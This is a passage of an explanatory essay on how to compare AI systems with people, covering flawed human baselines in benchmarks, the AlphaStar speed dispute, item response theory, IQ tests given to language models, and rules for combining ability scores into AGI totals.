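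The choice of tasks affects the comparison. When Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE, they tried candidate tasks on both crowdworkers and BERT, and dropped several on which BERT beat or nearly matched the crowdworkers. One was PAWS, which tests whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing. BERT scored 91.9 percent on it and people scored 84. SuperGLUE's initial human lead of nearly 20 points therefore overstates how far people were ahead in language tasks generally.

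Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that researchers had no adequate grounds for calling these systems superhuman, but that nobody had shown people to be better either. Because the faults favor machines in some cases and people in others, no fixed adjustment can correct the scores. Critics of AI can make the opposite mistake of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". A baseline set by a panel of trained, preselected workers who vote on every answer is an example of such an inflated standard.

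### Questions without a correct answer

Researchers can correct a wrong answer key, but questions about humour, morals or social life may have no right answer, only a range of reasonable opinions.

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested how often people agree with benchmark labels. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, moral permissibility and what other people believe, and recruited 117 people online at $15 an hour. Participants rated each answer option from 0 to 100, and their own confidence. Their answers matched the labels 69.7 percent of the time on average. Agreement was highest, at 88 percent, for simple ethical questions. It was 45 percent for judging whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would give 50.

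One of those remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Its label is "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. A system that agreed with the label would score a point over most people, but this would show only that it agrees with whoever wrote the label. Ying and colleagues used sliders instead of the original benchmarks' multiple-choice answers, which may explain some of the disagreement but hardly explains a result below chance.

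They recommend that benchmark designers base their labels on answers from samples of people large enough for the results to replicate. Designers should also record how much people disagree and how sure they are, and use tasks that resemble real situations. These recommendations are for testing whether a system is "human-like", meaning that its answers, errors and doubts resemble people's. A "human-level" system only has to be right as often as people are. A calculator that made human errors would be more human-like but less useful, so the recommendations matter less for arithmetic than for social judgment, which clinicians assess as part of adaptive functioning. A threshold for social judgment needs evidence of what ordinary adults would say.

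### Equal conditions

Even with a sound answer key, people and machines rarely take a test under the same conditions, and it can be hard to say what the same conditions would be. A program doesn't tire over thousands of items, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, so people who answer all of them in one sitting are at a disadvantage. Rest breaks remove that disadvantage but make the procedures different. The number of attempts can also differ. SuperGLUE's rules let a development team submit results up to six times a month and learn from each score, while a crowdworker answered each test item once.

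The problem remains even when software records every command, as in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. In December 2018, AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind (2019) said the games took place "under professional match conditions", but Scientific American reported that critics considered the contest unfair.

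In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019), of AI Impacts, examined the recorded commands. Measured by actions per minute, AlphaStar was slower than MaNa in the second game. It averaged 180 to MaNa's 270, and in their busiest five seconds it reached a rate of 495 to MaNa's 615.

But the figures count very different actions. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, with precise commands to individual units. Korzekwa compared AlphaStar's peaks with those in 15 tournament games between professionals, whose peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350 actions a minute. He found no clear case above 450 once he discounted repeated clicks and routine orders to the base. AlphaStar had at least one five-second burst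 in combat at nearly 500 actions a minute or more in every game it won against MaNa.

AlphaStar also received a list of all visible units across the whole map and sent its commands as coordinates, while a human player sees one screenful at a time and has to aim a mouse. In January 2019, MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map as people do. This is weak evidence that the wide view had decided AlphaStar's earlier wins, because the new version had only half as much training. Other versions with that little training had lost 94 percent of their games against the ones that beat MaNa. MaNa had also found a weakness in how the new version handled its units.

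Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar's speed was an advantage large enough to have substantially influenced the result, though he had to judge by eye which commands were part of combat. A former semi-professional player, commenting on a forum copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, rejected the complaint about speed, arguing that skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out the right actions very quickly, so a player who does it faster is better.

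The disagreement is about what the match was supposed to measure. Speed counts as a strength if the match tests who wins at StarCraft. Korzekwa wants to know who makes better decisions, which requires capping the machine's speed, and his analysis shows how much judgment it takes to choose a fair cap. DeepMind later restricted AlphaStar's actions and made it use a camera. This version still finished above 99.8 percent of players on the game's online service, which is stronger evidence of good decisions than the 5–0 victory.

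### Performance and competence

The argument over AlphaStar is partly about whether a result reflects a player's ability or the conditions in which the player was tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Fluent English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" and lose track of sentences with too many nested clauses. They know the grammar, but attention and memory limit how well they can use it.

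Psychologists distinguish a missing ability from an obstacle to showing it by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't understand gravity or just that they have poor control of their hands. When researchers show them objects that seem to float, babies stare longer than they do at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall. The same approach can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. To get around this, researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language, but he learned only some words and short phrases, and never its grammar.

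Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: giving the machine human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, and adapting the task to each. In image recognition, for example, a program may have to choose from a fixed list of labels while people can answer freely. An examiner could give people the same list. A program also receives the whole picture in equal detail, whereas people see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, so an examiner could blur part of the program's input.

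Written tests can underestimate the reasoning of people at the lower end of the adult range. An adult who reads poorly may fail a written reasoning problem but solve it when someone else reads it aloud. Using the written result as a baseline would make it too easy for a chatbot to appear superior.

Competence is a risky standard for declaring thresholds, however, because nobody can observe it directly. Defenders of a machine or a person can always blame a failure on some obstacle not yet removed. Firestone's examples suggest that it is reasonable to credit a hidden ability only after a fairer test has revealed it. In practice, performance may be what matters anyway, since an employer gains nothing from software that can reason about the company's forms but can't read them.

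### The missing lower end

Screening distorts a human baseline most when the question is about the least able adults. Suppose that adults' accuracy on a two-choice test is spread evenly from 50 percent (guessing) to 100 percent. The average is 75 percent, but it rises to 87.5 percent if examiners exclude everyone below the median. If panels of five from the remaining group then take a majority vote, and their errors are independent, the published human score is 98 percent. A system that scored 80 percent would be reported as 18 points below human level, even though it did better than 60 percent of adults.

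A system that beats such a baseline has very probably also passed the lower end of the human range on that test, but the baseline can't show when. If the system falls short, the baseline can't show whether it has passed the least able adults. Always giving the more common answer on BoolQ earns 62 percent without reading anything, and BERT scored 77 percent in 2019. Either figure might exceed the score of the weakest adult readers, but we can't tell from the selected panel's 89 percent.

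The median cut comes after other filters. People with very weak literacy are unlikely to sign up for online reading tasks, and the ReCoRD workers needed at least 50 previous jobs and a 95 percent acceptance rate. Many adults in the lowest literacy band of the OECD's survey probably could not get through SuperGLUE's instructions.

Better reporting would help with some of these problems. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that developers sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without saying which humans they mean. Their reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, requires developers to describe how they recruited and tested people, and how the human test conditions differed from the model's. Tedeschi and colleagues also want benchmark designers to publish every annotator's answers, so that others can calculate the best and worst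 individual scores. If the annotators were screened, though, even the worst score comes from someone who passed the screening.

Online games avoid part of the problem because they rate everyone who plays. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of StarCraft players, and the same ranking could have placed a weaker program above only 5 percent. But these players chose to play StarCraft, so they are unlikely to resemble adults in general.

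A baseline for the lower end of the adult range would need a representative sample, with nobody excluded for a low score, and a published result for each person. It would also have to distinguish people who can't do the task from people who can't read the instructions or don't care about the outcome, since all three groups may score no better than chance. Examiners could offer to read the questions aloud, pay for correct answers, and test the lowest scorers again on another day.

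## Putting people and machines on one scale

A human baseline compares people and machines on one test, but claims about "village idiot level" cover many tests. They need a scale on which a score means the same thing for every test and test-taker. Percentiles are the most familiar such scale. Psychologists also use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each person, and AI researchers have recently tried to rate questions by the share of the world's people who could answer them.

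### Percentiles at the bottom of the range

About 2.3 percent of people score below 70 on an IQ test, so a random sample of 100 adults contains only about two such people on average. The number varies by chance, and one such sample in ten contains nobody below 70, while about one in thirteen contains five or more.

If a system outscores exactly two of the 100 people in the sample, sampling error means its true position could be anywhere from the 0.2nd to the 7th percentile, or an IQ of 58 to 78. If it outscores 50, its true position is between IQs of about 96 and 104. The same sample is more than twice as precise in the middle of the scale as at the bottom.

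Examiners would have to test about 4,400 randomly chosen adults to find 100 who score below 70 on an IQ test. Setting the test's norms takes even more people, because each person is compared with others of the same age. An age band of 200 people would contain four or five who score below 70, which is very little evidence for setting the lowest norms.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) starts from the single question, or item. As *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (2021) explains, older methods had no clear way to separate the test taker from the test. A score of 80 percent might reflect an able person or easy questions. IRT estimates ability and difficulty separately. In one common version, the probability of a correct answer is

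P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the person's ability. Test designers usually put the average at 0 and count in standard deviations, so θ = −2 corresponds to an IQ of 70.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. Someone whose ability equals b has a 50 percent chance of success.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.
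- exp is the exponential function.

Suppose an item with b = −1 and a = 1.5 asks how much change a customer gets from $20 after spending $13.50. For an average adult (θ = 0), θ − b is 1, so the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82 percent. For an adult at θ = −2, θ − b is −1, and the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)), or 18 percent. A multiple-choice version with four options would raise that 18 percent to about 39 percent, because people who don't know the answer can guess. Some versions of IRT include an extra parameter for guessing.

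The formula can also convert a score into an estimate of ability. A system that gets 82 percent of such items right has an estimated θ of 0, the same as the average adult.

An item gives the most information about people whose ability is close to its difficulty. For an adult at θ = −2, one item with b = −2 is as informative as about 100 items with b = 2, if all have the same discrimination. A benchmark of graduate-level questions therefore reveals almost nothing about the least able adults, however long it is. Examiners can fix this by writing easy items. They can also deliberately recruit low scorers, because an item's difficulty should not depend on who takes it. They need a random sample only to convert θ into a percentile.

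That advantage weakens when the test takers are AI systems. Statistical methods that derive their scales from a group of test takers work well for people because human populations change slowly, but the set of available AI models changes every few months. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that applied a related technique, factor analysis, to different collections of language models. One found three underlying abilities, and the other found one general ability.

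### Difficulty as a share of humanity

In the 2025 version of *General Scales*, Zhou and colleagues introduced scales that don't depend on which systems take the test. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), rates what each question demands using 18 rubrics, or written scoring guides. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each rubric runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5 and above.

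OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these items, its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. But the five were among the paper's authors, and agreement on how to apply a rubric does not show that the rubric's levels match what people can do.

A system's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 percent of the relevant items correctly. Adding many more of the hardest items would push that average below 40 percent, but its ability would still be 4.3.

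Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb to link the levels to people. The knowledge levels correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, then undergraduate and graduate education. The researchers noticed that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) could answer a question at level *l*, or one in ten at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They then extended this rule to every scale.

One of Zhou and colleagues' own examples shows the risk. They suggest that the "Sally-Anne" puzzle may be level 4 for understanding minds. In the puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker must understand that Sally will look in the basket. Most children can solve it by about age five, so it cannot be a problem that only one person in 1,000 gets right, as level 4 would imply.

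Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to replace the rule of thumb with evidence. They define an item's level as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would succeed and B is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer at each level. With B = 10, an item that 10 percent of people can solve is at level 1, and one that 1 percent can solve is at level 2.

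Since nobody has given these items to a random sample of humanity, the researchers asked language models to estimate p. Each prompt contained the item, a description of the people who had taken it and their success rate. In one PISA question, students had to use a formula for walking to work out how fast a man walks, and 19 percent of the 15-year-olds tested got it right. The researchers asked the models what percentage of the world's population would succeed under similar conditions, allowing for differences in age, health and schooling, and for what people forget after they leave school.

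To check the method, the researchers gave five models the results from one subgroup, such as women or a single country, and asked for the success rate of everyone tested, which was already known. They used 27 wordings of the prompt. The errors below are average differences in percentage points, and the last column shows the error from assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

| Source of items | Text-only items | People tested | Error, by model | Error with no model |
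|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR, public-domain reasoning tests | 25 | Nearly 97,000 in the main sample, mostly students | 3.0–4.3 | 6.8 |
| PISA 2009, an international school survey | 64 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 8.7–11.2 | Not stated |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011, school mathematics and science | 300 | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 12.1–16.4 | 12.9 |
| UK Biobank, a timed reasoning test | 13 | 168,415 adults aged 40–69 | No check | No check |
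| ReliabilityBench, questions written to test AI | 401 | 189 US and UK residents aged 19–78 | No check | No check |

The models clearly helped on ICAR. On TIMSS, three of the five did worse than making no adjustment, and the best reduced the error by less than one point. The models also ranked the TIMSS items by difficulty less accurately, lowering the correlation with the true success rates from 0.83 to between 0.53 and 0.71.

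The check is also easier than the real task, because the subgroup is always part of the group whose score the model estimates, and everyone in both groups took the test. Extrapolating from American students to all of humanity is a much bigger step.

Romero and colleagues then compared the annotated levels with the estimated success rates and calculated a separate base for each kind of demand. The base was about 5 for knowledge, 17 for attention and 1.6 for comprehension. Going up four levels therefore makes success about 670 times rarer for knowledge questions, but only about seven times rarer for comprehension questions. For understanding other minds, higher-level items appeared easier for people, probably because there were too few items at levels 3 and 4.

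The paper reports that, once the scales are comparable, current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. This is plausible, since far fewer people reach a given rubric level in knowledge than in comprehension. But by the same arithmetic, even fewer reach that level in attention, so the finding depends on the levels that AI systems actually reached, which the paper doesn't list.

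### Using a language model to estimate human success

If a language model misjudges what people find difficult, its mistake becomes part of the scale that researchers use to compare language models with people. Romero and colleagues deny that their approach is circular, arguing that we could take the average human foot as a unit of length and still use it to measure people's feet. This is a good defence of measuring people in human units, but it doesn't address the objection that a language model estimated those units.

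Other researchers have tested how well models estimate difficulty without seeing human results. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), the estimates varied too little and understated how hard the questions were. Larger models were not reliably better, and the advanced ones gave similar estimates that differed from the students' results. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested models on a large reading and writing exam. GPT-4.1 did best, scoring 0.578 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites the same underestimation in ten models on 1,031 items from a national exam in Brazil.

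These results suggest that a model may overestimate how many people can answer a question that is easy for it. Someone using the method could then conclude that a system that fails the question is below nearly all adults, when many adults fail it too. The results don't directly refute the method, because Romero and colleagues gave their models a real success rate to start from.

The TIMSS results give more direct evidence. Romero and colleagues grouped countries by how well the models' estimates matched the real order of difficulty. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. The average error was nearly the same in both groups, so it doesn't reveal the failure in the second. Romero and colleagues see this as a useful measure of cultural distance, but most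 people live outside the English-speaking countries where the models did well.

The models also disagree about the success rate of the world as a whole. On TIMSS items, DeepSeek's estimates of world success differed from the pupils' actual success rates by 9 points on average, and the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore have differed from each other model's by at least 34 points on average, so the five models' estimates cannot all be close to the true rates for the world.

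A partial remedy is to ask models only which of two items is harder. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) found that such comparisons generally predicted difficulty better than absolute ratings, which require a model to know who is taking the test. But a ranking doesn't show what share of people can solve an item. Measuring that share requires testing people, including those with little schooling. The OECD's adult survey, which tests representative samples and includes very easy tasks, would be a better starting point for the lower end of the scale than school exams and volunteer studies.

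### The bottom of a logarithmic scale

Even perfect estimates of p would leave a problem at the lower end. A scale based on −log(p) separates rare abilities well but squeezes common ones together:

| Share of people who succeed | L, with B = 10 | Log-odds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.01 | −3.9 |
| 90% | 0.05 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 2.2 |
| 2% | 1.70 | 3.9 |

Five times as many people fail an item that 90 percent can solve as fail one that 98 percent can solve, yet the two items are only about 0.04 of a level apart. At the other end of the scale, items that 10 percent and 2 percent of people can solve are 0.70 of a level apart. Changing the base of the logarithm wouldn't help, because it multiplies every gap by the same factor.

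Small errors in p therefore matter a great deal. The best model's estimates on ICAR were off by three percentage points on average. If an item's true success rate is 95 percent, an error of that size could put the estimate as low as 92 percent or as high as 98 percent, a range that covers most of the distance between the first two rows of the table.

A simple fix is to use the natural logarithm of the odds of failure, ln((1 − p)/p), as in the last column. This treats both ends of the range alike. IRT measures difficulty in a similar way, so it doesn't compress the bottom of the range.

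Another difficulty is choosing which people to include. Romero and colleagues include people of all ages and note that counting babies and people with age-related cognitive decline may make "human level" easier for AI to reach. Children under five are about 8 percent of the world's population, so hardly any written question could have a success rate of 98 percent. Near the bottom, the scale would mostly separate people who can read from those who can't, including infants. A scale for the lower end of the adult range should include only adults. Time horizons, which measure a task by how long skilled people take to do it, have the opposite problem of leaving out the least able adults.

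### IQ tests given to language models

These scales can rank machines among people only if their items measure the same thing in both. The simplest way to put a machine on a human scale is to give it an IQ test and compare its score with human norms. Researchers have done this since at least 2024.

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), researchers gave language models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV), a widely used IQ test, and scored them against norms for people aged 25 to 29. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The team converted the test items into prompts of text and images, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. The team left out tasks that require drawing or handling objects, so it could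 not calculate a processing speed score.

The models generally scored at or above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory. In perceptual reasoning, which involves completing visual patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture, five of the six scored below the 1st percentile. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81 (10th percentile), compared with its verbal score of 145.

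If "village idiot level" means an IQ of 70, most of these models scored far above it in language and below it in visual reasoning. Floor effects in the norms make it impossible to tell how far below.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore built a new set of tests, the AIQ Benchmark, with a much wider range of difficulty. The longest sequence in the comparable WAIS-IV memory tasks has nine items, while AIQ's has 1,600. They tested six versions of Google's Gemini, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The odds of a correct answer were more than 50 times higher for the newest version than for the oldest. The models improved much less at noticing what was missing from a picture. However, AIQ scores compare models only with one another and don't measure where they rank among people.

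Two AIQ tests help explain the low visual scores. Both use the same equations about shapes on balanced scales, one in words and the other in a picture. The models nearly mastered the written version but improved more slowly on the visual one, which suggests that part of the difficulty was in reading the picture rather than in reasoning. In Firestone's terms, a low visual score shows poor performance but is only weak evidence of poor competence at reasoning.

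Later IQ figures come mostly from Tracking AI, a website that gives models an online pattern test from Mensa Norway. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored 136 on this public test but 116 on another that Tracking AI keeps offline. For people, those scores are at about the 99th and 86th percentiles. The gap may be due to contamination, meaning o3's training data could have included the public questions or their answers. One test may also be easier for models. By April 2026, the top score on the public test was 145, shared by Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT 5.4 Pro, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026). Only about one person in 740 would score that high, but the test uses one kind of puzzle and doesn't cover the full range of abilities in the WAIS.

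### Whether human norms apply to machines

A person's IQ is useful because it predicts performance beyond the test itself. People generally find the same items hard, so someone who solves difficult problems can almost always solve easy ones too. A machine's IQ score loses this predictive value if the items that are hard for the machine differ from those that are hard for people.

Suppose a test has 20 easy items at b = −2 and 20 hard ones at b = 2, all with a = 1.5. The average adult gets about 95 percent of the easy items and 5 percent of the hard ones right, for a total of 20. A machine that gets about 5 percent of the easy items and 95 percent of the hard ones right also scores 20. When all items have the same discrimination, IRT estimates ability from the total alone, so the person and the machine both get θ = 0 and an IQ of 100. An employer relying on that score would expect the machine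 to manage the easy work, but it would fail nearly all of it.

Real models show a less extreme version of this mismatch. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) estimated item difficulties separately for people and for language models. On questions about words such as "all" and "some", the two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.61 for transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Human difficulty therefore accounts for only a little over a third of the variation in difficulty for these models. For some kinds of question, an older type of model matched people better.

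The match also seems to improve as models become more capable. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) found that more complex models produced item difficulties closer to the human ones. But this doesn't hold for every ability. Rarity largely determines how hard a word is for people, yet Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found that the models answered AIQ's vocabulary questions about equally well as the words became rarer.

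Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance. In IRT terms, an item must have the same difficulty and discrimination for people and machines, so that a person and a machine of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must test for this before treating a machine's score as equivalent to a person's.

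The clearest failures so far come from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers did not group into the five personality traits that the test finds in people. This is weaker evidence about IQ tests, because their questions have correct answers and a habit of agreeing can't raise the score. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, raises a problem for both personality and IQ tests. It is unclear whether a model counts as one individual or a population, and IRT needs answers from many individuals to estimate an item's difficulty.

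Test designers can remove an item that works differently for two groups of people. Removing items that work differently for people and machines would make their scores more comparable, but it would spoil a test of "village idiot level". The removed items would include those that nearly every adult can solve and machines cannot, which are the best evidence that a system has not yet passed the lower end of the adult range.

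## Reaching one verdict from uneven abilities

Most of the models that took parts of the WAIS scored above nearly everyone in vocabulary and below nearly everyone in visual puzzles. To say whether a system with such an uneven profile has passed "village idiot level" as a whole, someone has to choose a rule for combining its scores. The choice matters less for people, because those who do well on one test usually do fairly well on the rest.

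### Why one level describes people fairly well

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. He proposed that a single quantity, *g* (for "general intelligence"), was responsible. Psychologists estimate *g* by finding the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation among people, called the first principal component. This component usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

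Suppose any two tests have a correlation of 0.5. With ten tests, the first principal component accounts for 55 percent of the variation. Someone who scores two standard deviations below the mean on one test, at about the 2nd percentile, will on average score one standard deviation below the mean on another, at about the 16th percentile. A single level is therefore a useful summary of a person, but it leaves out a lot.

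Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Others argue that tests would correlate even without a common cause, if each test draws on many small abilities and shares some of them with other tests.

### Whether models have a general factor

Krakauer applied the same method to AI, with language models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis uses the 19 models that had scores on all five of these:

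- MMLU, which covers academic knowledge;
- GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems;
- MATH, a set of competition problems;
- HumanEval, which requires short computer programs;
- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation, far more than in people. The share is so high partly because later models are better at nearly everything. A group that mixed six-year-olds with adults would show an unusually strong general factor for the same reason. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the share fell to 77 percent. He also cites a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found 66 percent in a much larger sample of 591 models.

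The "rise and fall" in his title comes from comparing models released at about the same time. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77 percent among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers stopped all following the same approach of bigger models and more data. But seven models is a very small sample, and the fall may have another cause. Average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods. Models near the top of a scale have less room to differ, which can weaken correlations even if no developer specialises. Krakauer had enough scores for only four models released after September 2024, too few to confirm a second factor.

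He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. After he removed the general component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, whether or not there are trade-offs. The individual correlations are more informative. Models that did better than expected on competition mathematics also tended to do so on graduate science (a correlation of 0.59), while those that did better than expected on school arithmetic tended to do worse than expected on graduate science (−0.80).

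Models seem to have a strong general factor, at least on written academic tests. None of the five benchmarks involves pictures or requires remembering something for a day.

Even a perfect general factor wouldn't give a model a single human level, because the correlations compare models only with one another. Five models could all score above 99 percent of people in vocabulary and below 99 percent of people in visual puzzles. If the models ranked in the same order on both tests, the two abilities would be perfectly correlated. One number could then rank the five models, but it wouldn't show where any of them stands among people. People as a group can't have such a split between abilities, because the norms for every test come from people's own scores, which makes the group average on each one.

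### Ten areas worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines a model's abilities into one total. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used hierarchy of human intelligence with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and narrow skills at the bottom. The paper scores ten broad areas, each worth ten points.

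| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a short list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
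| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story read two days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts in other answers | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each area's points are divided among narrower tasks, most of which a system either passes or fails. In memory retrieval, for example, both models earned four of the six points for producing ideas and words quickly. Neither earned any of the four points for avoiding invented facts, which require an error rate below 5 percent on short factual questions answered without a search tool.

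The zero for memory storage depends on strict conditions. The examiner shows the system something new, such as a set of faces with names, and asks about it in a separate session after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The system may not look anything up on the internet. A model that only recalls earlier parts of the same conversation gets credit for working memory instead.

In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish these scores still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no comparable total for the models of 2026.

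### Rules for combining the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, which gives the same percentage as taking the mean of the ten areas. Other rules give very different results from the same scores:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Effect of a very weak area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 57% | Strength elsewhere can make up for it |
| Median | 25% | 50% | It makes no difference how weak the area is |
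| Geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) | 0% | 0% | One zero reduces the result to zero |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | It alone determines the result |

A system that scored 57 percent in every area would have the same mean as GPT-5, but its lowest score would be 57 percent instead of 0. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 percent overall and 0 on memory storage, and would then be badly impaired by a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten area scores along with the total.

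The mean also depends on how the abilities are grouped. Working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval are three of the ten areas. If we averaged them into a single area and weighted the resulting eight areas equally, GPT-5 would score 65 percent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between the mean and the stricter rules. He calculates

AGI_*p* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

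where *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the area scores and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati's final score is the average over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7 percent and GPT-5 gets 24 percent, based on a slightly different set of GPT-5 scores with a mean of 58.

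Scores of zero are a problem for this formula, because zero can't be raised to a negative power. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, so he reports a geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5 instead of 0. That figure depends largely on the number he chose. With the area scores in the table above, replacing the zero with a thousandth of full marks gives 31 percent, a millionth gives 15 percent, and a billionth gives 8 percent.

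The final score is less sensitive to this choice, but it still depends heavily on the weakest area. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its mean would be only three points higher, but its coherence score would rise from 24 to about 54. That increase makes sense if a missing memory holds back everything else a system does. Otherwise, the rule greatly exaggerates a small improvement.

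Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on it, which is closer to GPT-5's 24 percent on his measure than to 58 percent. GPT-4's 7 percent is also close to the 6 percent it scored on a hard reasoning benchmark. The match is weak evidence, because the benchmark's designers could have raised or lowered the scores by choosing easier or harder puzzles. Fourati has also applied the formula to four models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on 17 other benchmarks, and again found weaknesses that the mean concealed.

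### What a low-scoring adult would get

In *A Definition of AGI*, only a full score corresponds to a kind of person, someone who has mastered every tested area. Hendrycks and colleagues say this is a higher standard than having a college degree. GPT-5's score of 57 percent is therefore not a percentile, and it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is better than the least able adults.

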